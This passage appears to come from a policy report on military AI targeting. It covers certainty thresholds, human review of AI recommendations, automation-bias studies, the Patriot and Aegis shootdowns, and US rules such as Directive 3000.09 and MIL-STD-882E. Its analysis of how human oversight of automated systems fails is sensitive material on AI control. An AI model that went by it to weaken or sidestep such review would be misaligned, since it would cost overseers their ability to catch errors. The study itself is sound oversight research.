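A confidence score is an especially poor substitute for legal certainty. The Cove's article imagines an Australian officer who receives a recommendation from an ally's model at 2.47 am, with a score of 0.94. The officer has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal adviser. The score may be badly calibrated. Even a well-calibrated score might mean a 94% chance that the vehicle is of a certain type, or that the man is the one on the list. It does not include the chance that the list is wrong or that a family has moved in next door. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection of civilians could gradually weaken if armed forces replace the qualitative judgements the law requires with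 probabilities.

That warning is persuasive for proportionality, since no sensor can measure whether harm is "excessive". It is less persuasive for whether a building is a barracks, which is a question of fact. Officers have always answered such questions with some probability of error, and it is better to measure that probability.

### Does the required certainty depend on the stakes?

Some legal scholars hold that the certainty required varies from one attack to another. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argue that a reasonable commander considers how valuable the target is and how much a mistake would harm civilians. Such a commander can accept more doubt about a truck that may be about to explode at a checkpoint than about a warehouse that may hold spare tyres. This reasoning is close to the threshold formula from decision theory.

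The best argument for varying the required certainty with the circumstances is that a fixed standard would demand as much certainty before an attack on a lone vehicle in the desert as before an attack on a block of flats. An army could hardly defend itself in the desert under a standard strict enough for the flats, and a standard loose enough for the desert would be reckless in town.

Most of the objections to this view concern its claim that an attacker can be less certain when the target is more valuable. Few people object to requiring more certainty when more civilians are at risk. Suppose a commander regards killing a civilian by mistake as nine times as bad as letting an ordinary fighter escape. The formula gives a threshold of 90%. He then hears that the man may be a senior leader, whose escape would be ten times as bad as an ordinary fighter's. The threshold falls to 9 / (9 + 10),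 or 47%, so he may kill a man who is more likely than not to be somebody else. People would lose protection because they happened to resemble an important enemy.

The text of the Protocol also seems to conflict with this view. The presumption of civilian status has no exception for valuable targets, and military advantage is weighed in the proportionality test, which applies only after the attacker has identified a lawful target. Defenders of the view can reply that "doubt" can't mean any doubt at all, or no one could ever attack, and that reasonable people consider the stakes when deciding whether they are sure enough.

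An attacker estimates the value of his own target and has a strong incentive to overestimate it, while the civilians whom a mistake would harm have no say. Soldiers also have to learn the standard and apply it when they are tired and frightened, and two words on a card are easier to remember than a ratio.

A fixed minimum well above even odds, which the formula could raise but not lower, would answer most of these objections. The required certainty would then rise with the number of civilians a mistake could kill. The target's value and urgency would still count, but through the rule on feasible precautions. The law expects fewer checks when there is less time for them, as with a fleeing leader or an incoming missile. The ship's crew from the earlier example, who fire at a 20% chance of a missile, would be an exception to this minimum. Most people would probably accept an exception for defence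 against an object flying straight at the ship in an area where no airliner should be, but many would not accept one for an attack on a man in a car.

### How targeting practice already grades strikes

Although scholars disagree, US forces have graded strikes by their expected consequences for decades, mostly in words and ranks instead of error rates.

An attacker must first positively identify the target, which US rules of engagement in Iraq in 2003 defined as reasonable certainty that it was a legitimate military target. For drone strikes outside areas of active hostilities, President Obama's 2013 guidance required "near certainty" that the terrorist was present and that no non-combatants would be injured or killed. Nobody attached a percentage to either phrase, but the second is plainly stricter. It applied where a mistake would be politically damaging and the target was rarely an immediate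 threat to American troops.

Manuals govern how a target gets onto the list. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page instruction on developing and validating targets. The instruction warns that a lack of diligence can, in extreme cases, have strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies.

Collateral damage estimation comes next. The US method has five levels, and a strike goes through as many of them as it needs.

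1. Staff confirm the identification and check whether civilians or protected objects lie within the weapon's danger area.
2. If they do, staff compare the size of the target and the likely spread of the weapon's effects.
3. They look for a smaller or different weapon that would spare the surroundings.
4. They refine the attack, for example with a delayed fuse, so that the bomb explodes underground, or a different direction of approach.
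5. If civilians would still be in danger, they estimate how many would die, using the type of building, the usual number of people in it and the time of day.

Strikes with higher estimates of civilian deaths need approval from someone more senior. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had to approve any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all had been approved. Requiring senior approval makes a senior person answerable and probably discourages commanders from proposing some strikes, but it does not guarantee that any will be rejected.

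Grading by expected harm also has a gap, as Minab shows, because casualty estimates assume the target has been identified correctly. If the file describes a building on a naval base, staff look up how many people such a building usually holds and assume they are sailors. The strike then appears to pose little risk to civilians and gets less scrutiny than a strike on a known school would.

Older figures suggest that this gap is the main source of civilian harm. The law professor Gregory McNeal, who studied the method around 2011, reported that when planned American strikes harmed civilians, the cause was failed identification in about 70% of cases and a malfunctioning weapon in 22%. Only 8% resulted from a deliberate decision that the military advantage justified the harm. If those shares still roughly hold, better identification would address most of the problem, while a limit on expected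 casualties would address a small part of it.

One remedy would be to let doubts about the evidence trigger a higher level of approval as well. The Cove's article proposes a similar rule, under which a second officer would have to agree to any AI-recommended strike above a threshold. A unit could base the threshold on estimated civilian harm or on whether the recommendation came from an ally's system. A separate flag would mark recommendations from a model that had just been updated or whose training data nobody could vouch for. The flag would not stop the strike, but it would require better records and could lead to a review afterwards. The legal adviser would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence that doesn't depend on the AI. If such a rule had covered the age of the intelligence, the school in Minab would have needed another check, however few civilians the file showed. But the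 commanders there bypassed an alert, so the rule would need to block approval until somebody has done the check.

### The joint targeting doctrine of 2026

People need time to take all these steps. The new edition of the US joint targeting doctrine, which the department approved in April 2026 without announcing it, covers situations in which they may not have that time. Bloomberg reported its contents on 25 June, but the department has not released the text, so the 2018 edition is still the only public one. Under the new edition, AI could initiate actions while people monitor them, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* by the software company SoftwareSeni. The company takes this to mean that a commander would supervise AI-generated targets, watch for civilians and hold a veto, sometimes for only a few seconds.

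That is one company's reading of a news report about an unpublished document, and it may overstate the change. Joint doctrine guides commanders but does not repeal the department's policy on autonomous weapons. As the officer in Global Security Review points out, the Army's targeting manual still gives commanders final authority over target approval and the level of risk. According to SecurityWeek, Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, has said he can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but only if people are confident that it will direct violence where they intend.

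If the reading is right, though, most of the grading described above would have to happen before the fighting starts. An officer who has only a few seconds to veto an attack can't run a five-level damage estimate, call a legal adviser or pass the decision up to a general. Somebody would have to write the degree of certainty, the permitted kinds of target and the maximum acceptable risk to civilians into the software in advance, as numbers. The law has so far worked without such numbers, and the department has not published any.

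## Does human approval make AI error tolerable?

Many policies accept a model that makes mistakes because a person approves its outputs before anyone acts on them. An officer with a few seconds to veto an attack is an extreme case. Human approval works only if the person notices and rejects the wrong outputs.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need information that doesn't come from the software they are checking. If a model has labelled a lorry as a missile launcher, an officer who looks at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake. A patrol that can see the lorry from the road would be a much better check. The officer also needs enough time to call the patrol, the skill to know when a call is worthwhile, and the authority to refuse the recommendation without being punished for the delay.

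Human approval can become a reflex. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a medical machine that kept stopping with poorly explained error messages. Operators pressed "P" to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses, though a log of the treatment would have shown human approval at every step.

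### Experiments on wrong advice

The most direct military evidence comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten more rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look and part of the aircraft hidden. The cadets gave an answer, usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change it. About half the advice was wrong.

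The main result comes from the five easier rounds, in which the cadets could check the advice against a guide. Wrong advice from the AI led cadets to change a right answer to a wrong one 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%). The rate was 18.2% among 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken the same test. Both figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

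Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't assign military education at random. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. People who can't do a task have good reason to follow advice, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of this gap in skill.

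Cadets in a real headquarters might do worse than 8.3%. The experiment made them commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, a step that a busy targeting cell may skip. Ten rounds were also too few for them to get bored, and the AI was wrong half the time, which gave them little reason to trust it. The experiment did not cover errors of omission, in which the software raises no alert and the person also misses the threat.

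The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust a bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably misleading, because the AI was right in only about half of the trials counted. People would have to have kept their first answer in about nine out of ten trials where the AI was right, and many must have kept it because it was already correct.

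*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an earlier, larger experiment that used the same task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI leads to overconfidence in it. But the rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they don't measure how often the AI misled people.

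### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot's several settings with those of Aegis, the US Navy's equivalent.

| Patriot setting | Who identifies the object | Who decides to fire | Closest Aegis setting |
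|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Crew | Crew | Manual identification |
| Automatic identification | Software | Crew | Identification doctrine |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Software, which also ranks the threats | Crew | Auto SM |
| Automatic engagement | Software | Software, unless the crew stop it | Auto-Special |

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries defended against ballistic missiles. Their crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 23 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards an air base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen.

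The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the inquiry's findings. The computer recognised missiles by their flight path and other signs, including the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. The descending Tornado met the computer's criteria, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of just those Iraq was known to have.

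The crew did check, but they had almost no way to find out that the computer was wrong. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply, because the Tornado's IFF had a fault that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

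The crew could still have held fire. They had about a minute to decide, and the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

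In April, another Patriot battery shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed all three incidents. It found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, that air-defence systems shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for this war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries in operation, there were possibly millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen.

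Human approval did not reliably prevent these errors. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack. According to Breaking Defense, John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

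The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The drawback is that checking takes time and ballistic missiles arrive quickly. Patriot had stopped at least eight of the nine missiles it engaged, and probably all nine.

### The Navy's experience with Aegis

Aegis can also fire without human input, but the Navy has put more weight on its crews' judgement. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning, but it also told them to assume that an aircraft was hostile if it gave no correct IFF reply and time was short. In that situation, the Navy's human-centred procedure led to much the same result as Patriot's software.

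In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending. Unlike the Patriot crew, they would have avoided their error by accepting the computer's output.

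A recent case looks more like the Tornado's. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a returning US Navy fighter for an anti-ship missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship's IFF and data link had been failing on and off for weeks, but the sailors on watch didn't know the IFF wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group.

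The cruiser fired at a second fighter about a minute later and narrowly missed. By then somebody had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer running the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The inquiry held the ship's captain responsible and found that he could have understood and dealt with the faulty equipment.

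These accidents show that relying on human judgement replaces some errors with others, and that crews on both systems made mistakes when the equipment they used for checking had failed. The accidents can't show whether the Army's approach or the Navy's produces fewer errors. That would require knowing how often each kind of crew correctly overruled its system, and there seem to be no public figures.

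### When better software makes review worse

Psychologists have warned since the 1980s that people supervise a machine less well as it becomes more reliable. Some philosophers call this the control problem. It has several causes:

- Even highly motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens.
- People come to assume that a machine that is nearly always right doesn't need checking.
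- Their own skills fade when they no longer do the work themselves.
- The software may use more data, and work faster, than any person could, so they can't redo its calculations.

The problem affects experts as well as novices, and training does little to remove it. It is dangerous when software is reliable enough for people to stop checking it but still makes mistakes that matter. It doesn't arise with an obviously poor system, because users keep checking the work, and careless supervision of a nearly perfect system does little harm.

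Experimental evidence supports this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

In the earlier example, reviewers who corrected 80% of a model's errors cut its error rate from 10% to 2%. Suppose the army then buys a model that is wrong only 3% of the time, but the reviewers relax and catch only 20% of its errors. The error rate after review rises to 2.4%, slightly worse than with the old model. If the reviewers still caught half of the errors, the rate would fall to 1.5%. The control problem alone is therefore not a reason to prefer a less accurate model.

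One response is to keep such systems out of grave decisions unless they make considerably fewer errors than a skilled person. Another is to have software do only the parts it does almost perfectly, so that people can concentrate fully on the rest. In air defence, for example, the computer could calculate the interception while the crew identified the aircraft. That would help only if the crew had better information than the Patriot crew did. Even then, they might be too slow against a large salvo.

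A limit stated only as an accuracy figure describes the software but not the conditions in which people review its output. The figure can also change greatly depending on what is counted. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in 20,000, but it engaged only 11 targets, so 18% of its engagements were against its own side. A useful limit would specify the share of wrong actions that remain after review, measured with ordinary crews working at a realistic pace and with some of their equipment broken.

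### Ways to improve review

Training is the most common proposal. The West Point results are encouraging, but they don't show which part of the cadets' education helped, if any did. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI could make people trust it too much, although their survey compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a course. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users, with requalification where appropriate. Their evidence comes from case studies of accidents rather than trials.

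Certification would mean more if it tested whether officers catch errors. Instructors could plant 50 wrong recommendations among several hundred correct ones during an exercise and count how many the officers rejected. They would also need to count the correct recommendations rejected, since an officer who rejected everything would catch all 50. To choose realistic errors, they would have to know where the software tends to fail. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for certifying systems before the military awards a contract, partly to reveal such weaknesses.

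A second reviewer adds little if they make the same mistakes as the first. Two people who each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were independent, but they could miss nearly 20% if they looked at the same screen and trusted the same faulty IFF. The second person also has to speak up. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists "lack of forceful backup" among the causes of the Gettysburg shootdown. A second reviewer at another headquarters, with different sensors, would probably add more than another sailor in the same room. The Tornado inquiry offers some support for this, since it thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft if they had seen the wider air picture.

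Showing people how uncertain the software is can help them decide which cases to check, but it can also lead them to put less effort into the others. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants made less effort when the AI was confident. Participants also gave its predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy in the experiment was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who could see the AI's prediction.

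Copying that policy in targeting would be risky because it depends on confident predictions usually being right. The Air Force software that was 90% confident and 25% accurate would have sent its worst mistakes through without review. A display could instead show whether the inputs are working. On the Gettysburg, a warning that the IFF had failed would probably have been more useful than any confidence score.

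These accidents give some support to Santoro's proposal to have people watch for system-wide failures instead of second-guessing single decisions. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises before 2003, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy found that the IFF software problem affected other types of ship, and it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to TWZ. In both cases there were signs of trouble well before the shootdown. A supervisor with the power to act on them could have required a second source of identification until engineers had repaired the equipment.

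But only someone on the spot could have stopped the Gettysburg's second missile, about a minute after the first.

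## Do United States rules become stricter as the consequences grow?

The main US rules become stricter as the possible harm grows, but they do not set an error rate for AI or specify how many wrong outputs a reviewer may miss. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of weapons, but it does not apply to most of the AI in logistics and planning. An engineering standard determines how thoroughly developers test software that could hurt someone.

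### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) governs how the department develops, buys, tests and uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. These weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise an "appropriate" level of human judgment. The word is deliberately flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon, as the US government explained in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

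The judgment can also come well before the attack, in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Suppose a commander checks that a valley contains no civilian vehicles and then sends an autonomous drone to hunt tanks there for two hours. That could meet the standard even though nobody approves the individual attacks.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official says that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. The directive does not require this, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose and attack targets on their own.

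The standard for a weapon is "sufficient confidence" that it will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. It must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get the operator's input. If developers later change the software, they must retest it to make sure its safety features still work. The services must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for further tests.

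Before development starts, the directive requires reviewers to verify that there are plans to test the weapon to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". The same principle applies to the weapon's safety features and controls. A weapon that attacks vehicles in towns should therefore need more testing than one that attacks warships on the open sea, but the directive gives no way of working out how much more. Either 300 or 3,000 trials without a failure could pass as "sufficient".

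The glossary comes closer to the idea of a tolerable error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. The threshold formula describes the same trade-off between mistaken attacks and missed threats, but the glossary doesn't weight the two errors or give a number for the acceptable level.

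An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This definition clearly covers a drone that attacks a bus it has misidentified as a tank. It is less clear whether the definition covers a strike like the one in Minab, where the missile seems to have hit the building the planners chose and the mistake was about what the building was.

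The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee research priorities that include setting "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The department does not appear to have published any such thresholds.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The officials verify, among other things, that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, that a legal review has taken place, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon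 quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings come to differ substantially from what the officials approved.

Many weapons are exempt from this review, and many AI systems fall outside the directive altogether.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Is senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Yes | Yes, twice |
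| Missile that homes in on a tank the operator chose | Yes | No |
| Ship's automatic defence against missiles, supervised by the crew | Yes | No |
| Headquarters software that proposes targets | Generally no | No |
| Unarmed drone that delivers ammunition | No | No |
| Forecast of spare parts | No | No |

Whether a weapon needs senior approval depends more on its autonomy than on the harm it could do. An autonomous drone that hunts tanks in an empty desert needs two approvals. A missile that an operator aims at a house in a city needs neither, although it could easily kill more civilians. (The strike itself would still go through the casualty estimates that US forces use in targeting.)

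The exemption for supervised defences makes sense because a crew that waits too long to stop a missile may die. It covers weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on ships, vehicles and bases, and only when they target equipment rather than people. But Patriot and Aegis appear to fit this exemption when they fire automatically under supervision, and they fit the one for semi-autonomous weapons when the crew approves each shot. The weapons behind some of the best-documented fatal mistakes would therefore not need senior approval, although they would still have to meet the testing requirements.

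The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must notify Congress of each waiver and, until 2029, report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

Limiting the directive to "weapon systems" produces odder results. A semi-autonomous weapon may include software that points out possible targets to its operator or ranks the chosen ones, so the directive covers such software aboard an armed drone. It generally doesn't cover the same software when it runs in a headquarters and sends suggestions to whichever unit is free, even though more strikes may then depend on it.

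### How the safety standard grades software

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* (2012) covers a wider range of equipment, trucks as well as missiles, if the contract calls for it. Engineers start from the worst result that a hazard could have:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million.
- Critical: a permanent partial disability, three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million.
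- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one day of work, or a loss of at least $100,000.
- Negligible: anything less.

Each level also has an equivalent for environmental damage. For most hazards, engineers then estimate how likely the accident is and read off a risk level of low, medium, serious or high. This is very close to a graded limit on errors. To keep the risk at medium or below, a catastrophic hazard must be "improbable", which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. A critical hazard may be "remote", meaning unlikely but possible during the life of an item. A marginal one may be "occasional", and a negligible one may happen often.

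For software, engineers assess how much control it has instead of how likely it is to fail because, according to the standard, past data cannot show how often a single software function will fail. Testing is not a practical way to show this at the strictest level either. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about three million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million.

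| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nobody can safely step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to step in, or an operator must act at once on what the software shows | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: a person completes the command or makes the decision, with independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
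| 4. Influential: informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The number in each cell determines the work. At 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At 2 they can leave out the code, and at 3 the design as well. At 4 they only have to run safety tests, and at 5 they need do nothing. ("Autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" have different meanings here from those in the directive.)

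For example, if software that warns of a failing helicopter gearbox misses a fault, the helicopter may crash, so the severity is catastrophic. As long as mechanics also inspect the gearbox regularly and a separate sensor can alert the pilot, the software is one of several independent safeguards, so it belongs in row 3 and gets a 2. If the army then drops the inspections and removes the sensor, a missed fault can lead straight to a crash. The unchanged software moves to row 2 and gets a 1, and developers have to analyse its code too.

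Software that proposes targets can also have catastrophic results, since a wrong proposal could lead to a strike on civilians. If analysts check each proposal against other sensors and a second headquarters has to agree, the software seems to belong in row 3 and gets a 2, like the gearbox software with inspections. If the approving officer sees only the image the software has already labelled, there is no independent safeguard, so the software would fit better in row 2 and get a 1, like a drone that picks its own targets while nobody can intervene.

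These placements are judgements, and a programme office might argue for a lower row. But the matrix treats a logistics tool and a targeting tool the same if both can kill and both have the same kind of backup. A forecast of how many pumps a brigade will need would get a 5, provided a shortage couldn't hurt anyone.

The matrix also sensibly allows less analysis when a human must give approval, but only where there are independent safeguards. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such safeguards. The standard ranks training and procedures last among the ways to reduce risk, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone when a hazard is critical or catastrophic.

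### What the safety standard leaves out

The severity scale reaches its maximum at one death, so software that could kill a single mechanic gets the same score as software that could destroy a school full of people. The standard therefore gets no stricter beyond that point, which most weapons and much maintenance software have already reached.

It also measures accidents, which it defines as events that cause unintended death, injury or damage. An ammunition plan that sends trucks to the wrong artillery battery might lose a battle without causing an accident.

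A more basic limitation is that the matrix governs how much work developers do but sets no accuracy figure. A target-recognition model could complete every task required for software rated 1 and still label only 60% of objects correctly. Developers may also skip tasks, in which case the programme manager either pays for the missing work or asks for formal acceptance of the risk, which counts as high for software rated 1 and serious for software rated 2. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts either level of risk.

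Machine learning fits this scheme badly. Reading a neural network's code reveals little about how it will label a picture, because its behaviour comes mostly from millions of numbers set during training. In 2023 a speaker at a conference of NDIA, a US defence industry association, noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning.

The standard's reason for leaving out probability is also weaker for such models. A developer can estimate an image classifier's error rate by running it on thousands of pictures and counting its mistakes, which is impossible for many faults in ordinary software. If the pictures resemble those in the field, the table of severity and probability might suit a classifier better than the software matrix does. Thousands of pictures are too few to show an error rate of one in a million, but they are enough to tell 1% from 40%, which is the open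 question for many targeting tools.

The department revised the 2012 text in September 2023, issuing Change 1 as part of its plan to reduce civilian harm, according to DeLuca and Vega (2024) in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing by two Pentagon engineers. A working group had by then found 62 gaps in the standard. A new edition, 882F, was to follow only if the group recommended it and the department's standards council approved. It does not seem to have appeared, as the catalogue entry in GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) still listed Change 1 as the current version in June 2026. Programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons as part of the safety process, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. That requirement alone doesn't show engineers how to assess the hazards of a neural network.

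### From the 2024 framework to NSPM-11

For about 19 months, United States policy regulated AI across national security according to its use. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The accompanying framework banned a few uses and required extra risk assessment, testing and oversight for "high-impact" ones. Because it classified uses rather than weapons, it could in principle cover software that the directive leaves out.

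The Trump administration has put more emphasis on speed. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum encouraging his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, NOTUS reports. He also asked it to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend.

In the threshold formula, this means that wrongly holding back usually does more harm than wrongly going ahead. That is plausible for a maintenance tool, where the alternative is to swap parts until the fault disappears. It may also be right about the overall pace of adoption, since an army that falls far behind could lose many of its own soldiers. But it is a poor guide to a deliberate strike, where a mistake may kill a family and waiting a day may do little harm. A single statement about risk for every use gives officials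 no reason to be more careful with a strike than with a maintenance tool.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI. It also rescinds Biden's memorandum and "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum professes support for civil liberties but does little to protect them.

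Under the new memorandum, all AI that the national security agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the agencies must test it. These four requirements are the same for a parts forecast and a target list. Reliability here means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. No system that produces estimates can meet that definition literally, so someone has to decide how many errors a system can make and still count as performing as required.

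The memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a more detailed policy for AI in national security systems, as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. The civilian rules require more testing and oversight for high-impact AI, so the new policy may again set stricter requirements where the consequences are greater. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. These methods could include limits on errors, although some may remain secret.

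The memorandum also ordered an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The department does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. By law, the department must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some members could learn of a new version before the public does.

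Politicians disagree about how worrying a revision would be. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, was more concerned that any policy could be out of date within six months, and thought the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries build. Michael Horowitz, whom the Biden administration had asked to carry out the previous update, was less troubled than many critics. He said that he and his colleagues had written the directive to adapt to new technology, and he trusts the armed forces to prioritise reliable weapons.

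That trust is reasonable for failures that soldiers can see, such as a drone that misses or turns back towards its own side. It is less reasonable when the software misidentifies a target. If a weapon strikes a lorry that the software wrongly labelled as a launcher, the crew may record a success, and nobody will complain that the weapon is unreliable.

### Should software that selects targets count as a weapon?

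A revised directive could change what counts as a weapon as well as what the rules require, for example by treating target-selecting software as a weapon. This change has obvious appeal after the Iran campaign, in which AI helped US forces attack 2,000 targets in four days. A fault in the software that fills the target list can spoil hundreds of strikes, compared with one for a fault in a missile's guidance.

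If the department only added such software to the definition, Maven would have to meet the directive's standards for testing, training and user interfaces. It would still not need senior approval, because people choose from its suggestions, which would make it semi-autonomous. To require that approval, the department would also have to narrow the exemption for semi-autonomous systems.

It would also be hard to decide which software selects targets. Maven serves analysts who only want to know where the enemy is, and the same system may one day plan ammunition deliveries. A symbol an analyst places on a map may later become a target. A broad definition would cover much of the army's mapping and intelligence software and require new tests for each significant update, while a narrow one would encourage developers to describe their products as mapping tools.

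In a July 2026 Just Security article, Noah Tan argues that the directive's definitions need an update, not an overhaul, although he considers the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" a serious gap. A great advantage of the existing definitions is that they depend on what the operator does rather than on how sophisticated the machine is, so they don't become obsolete whenever the technology improves.

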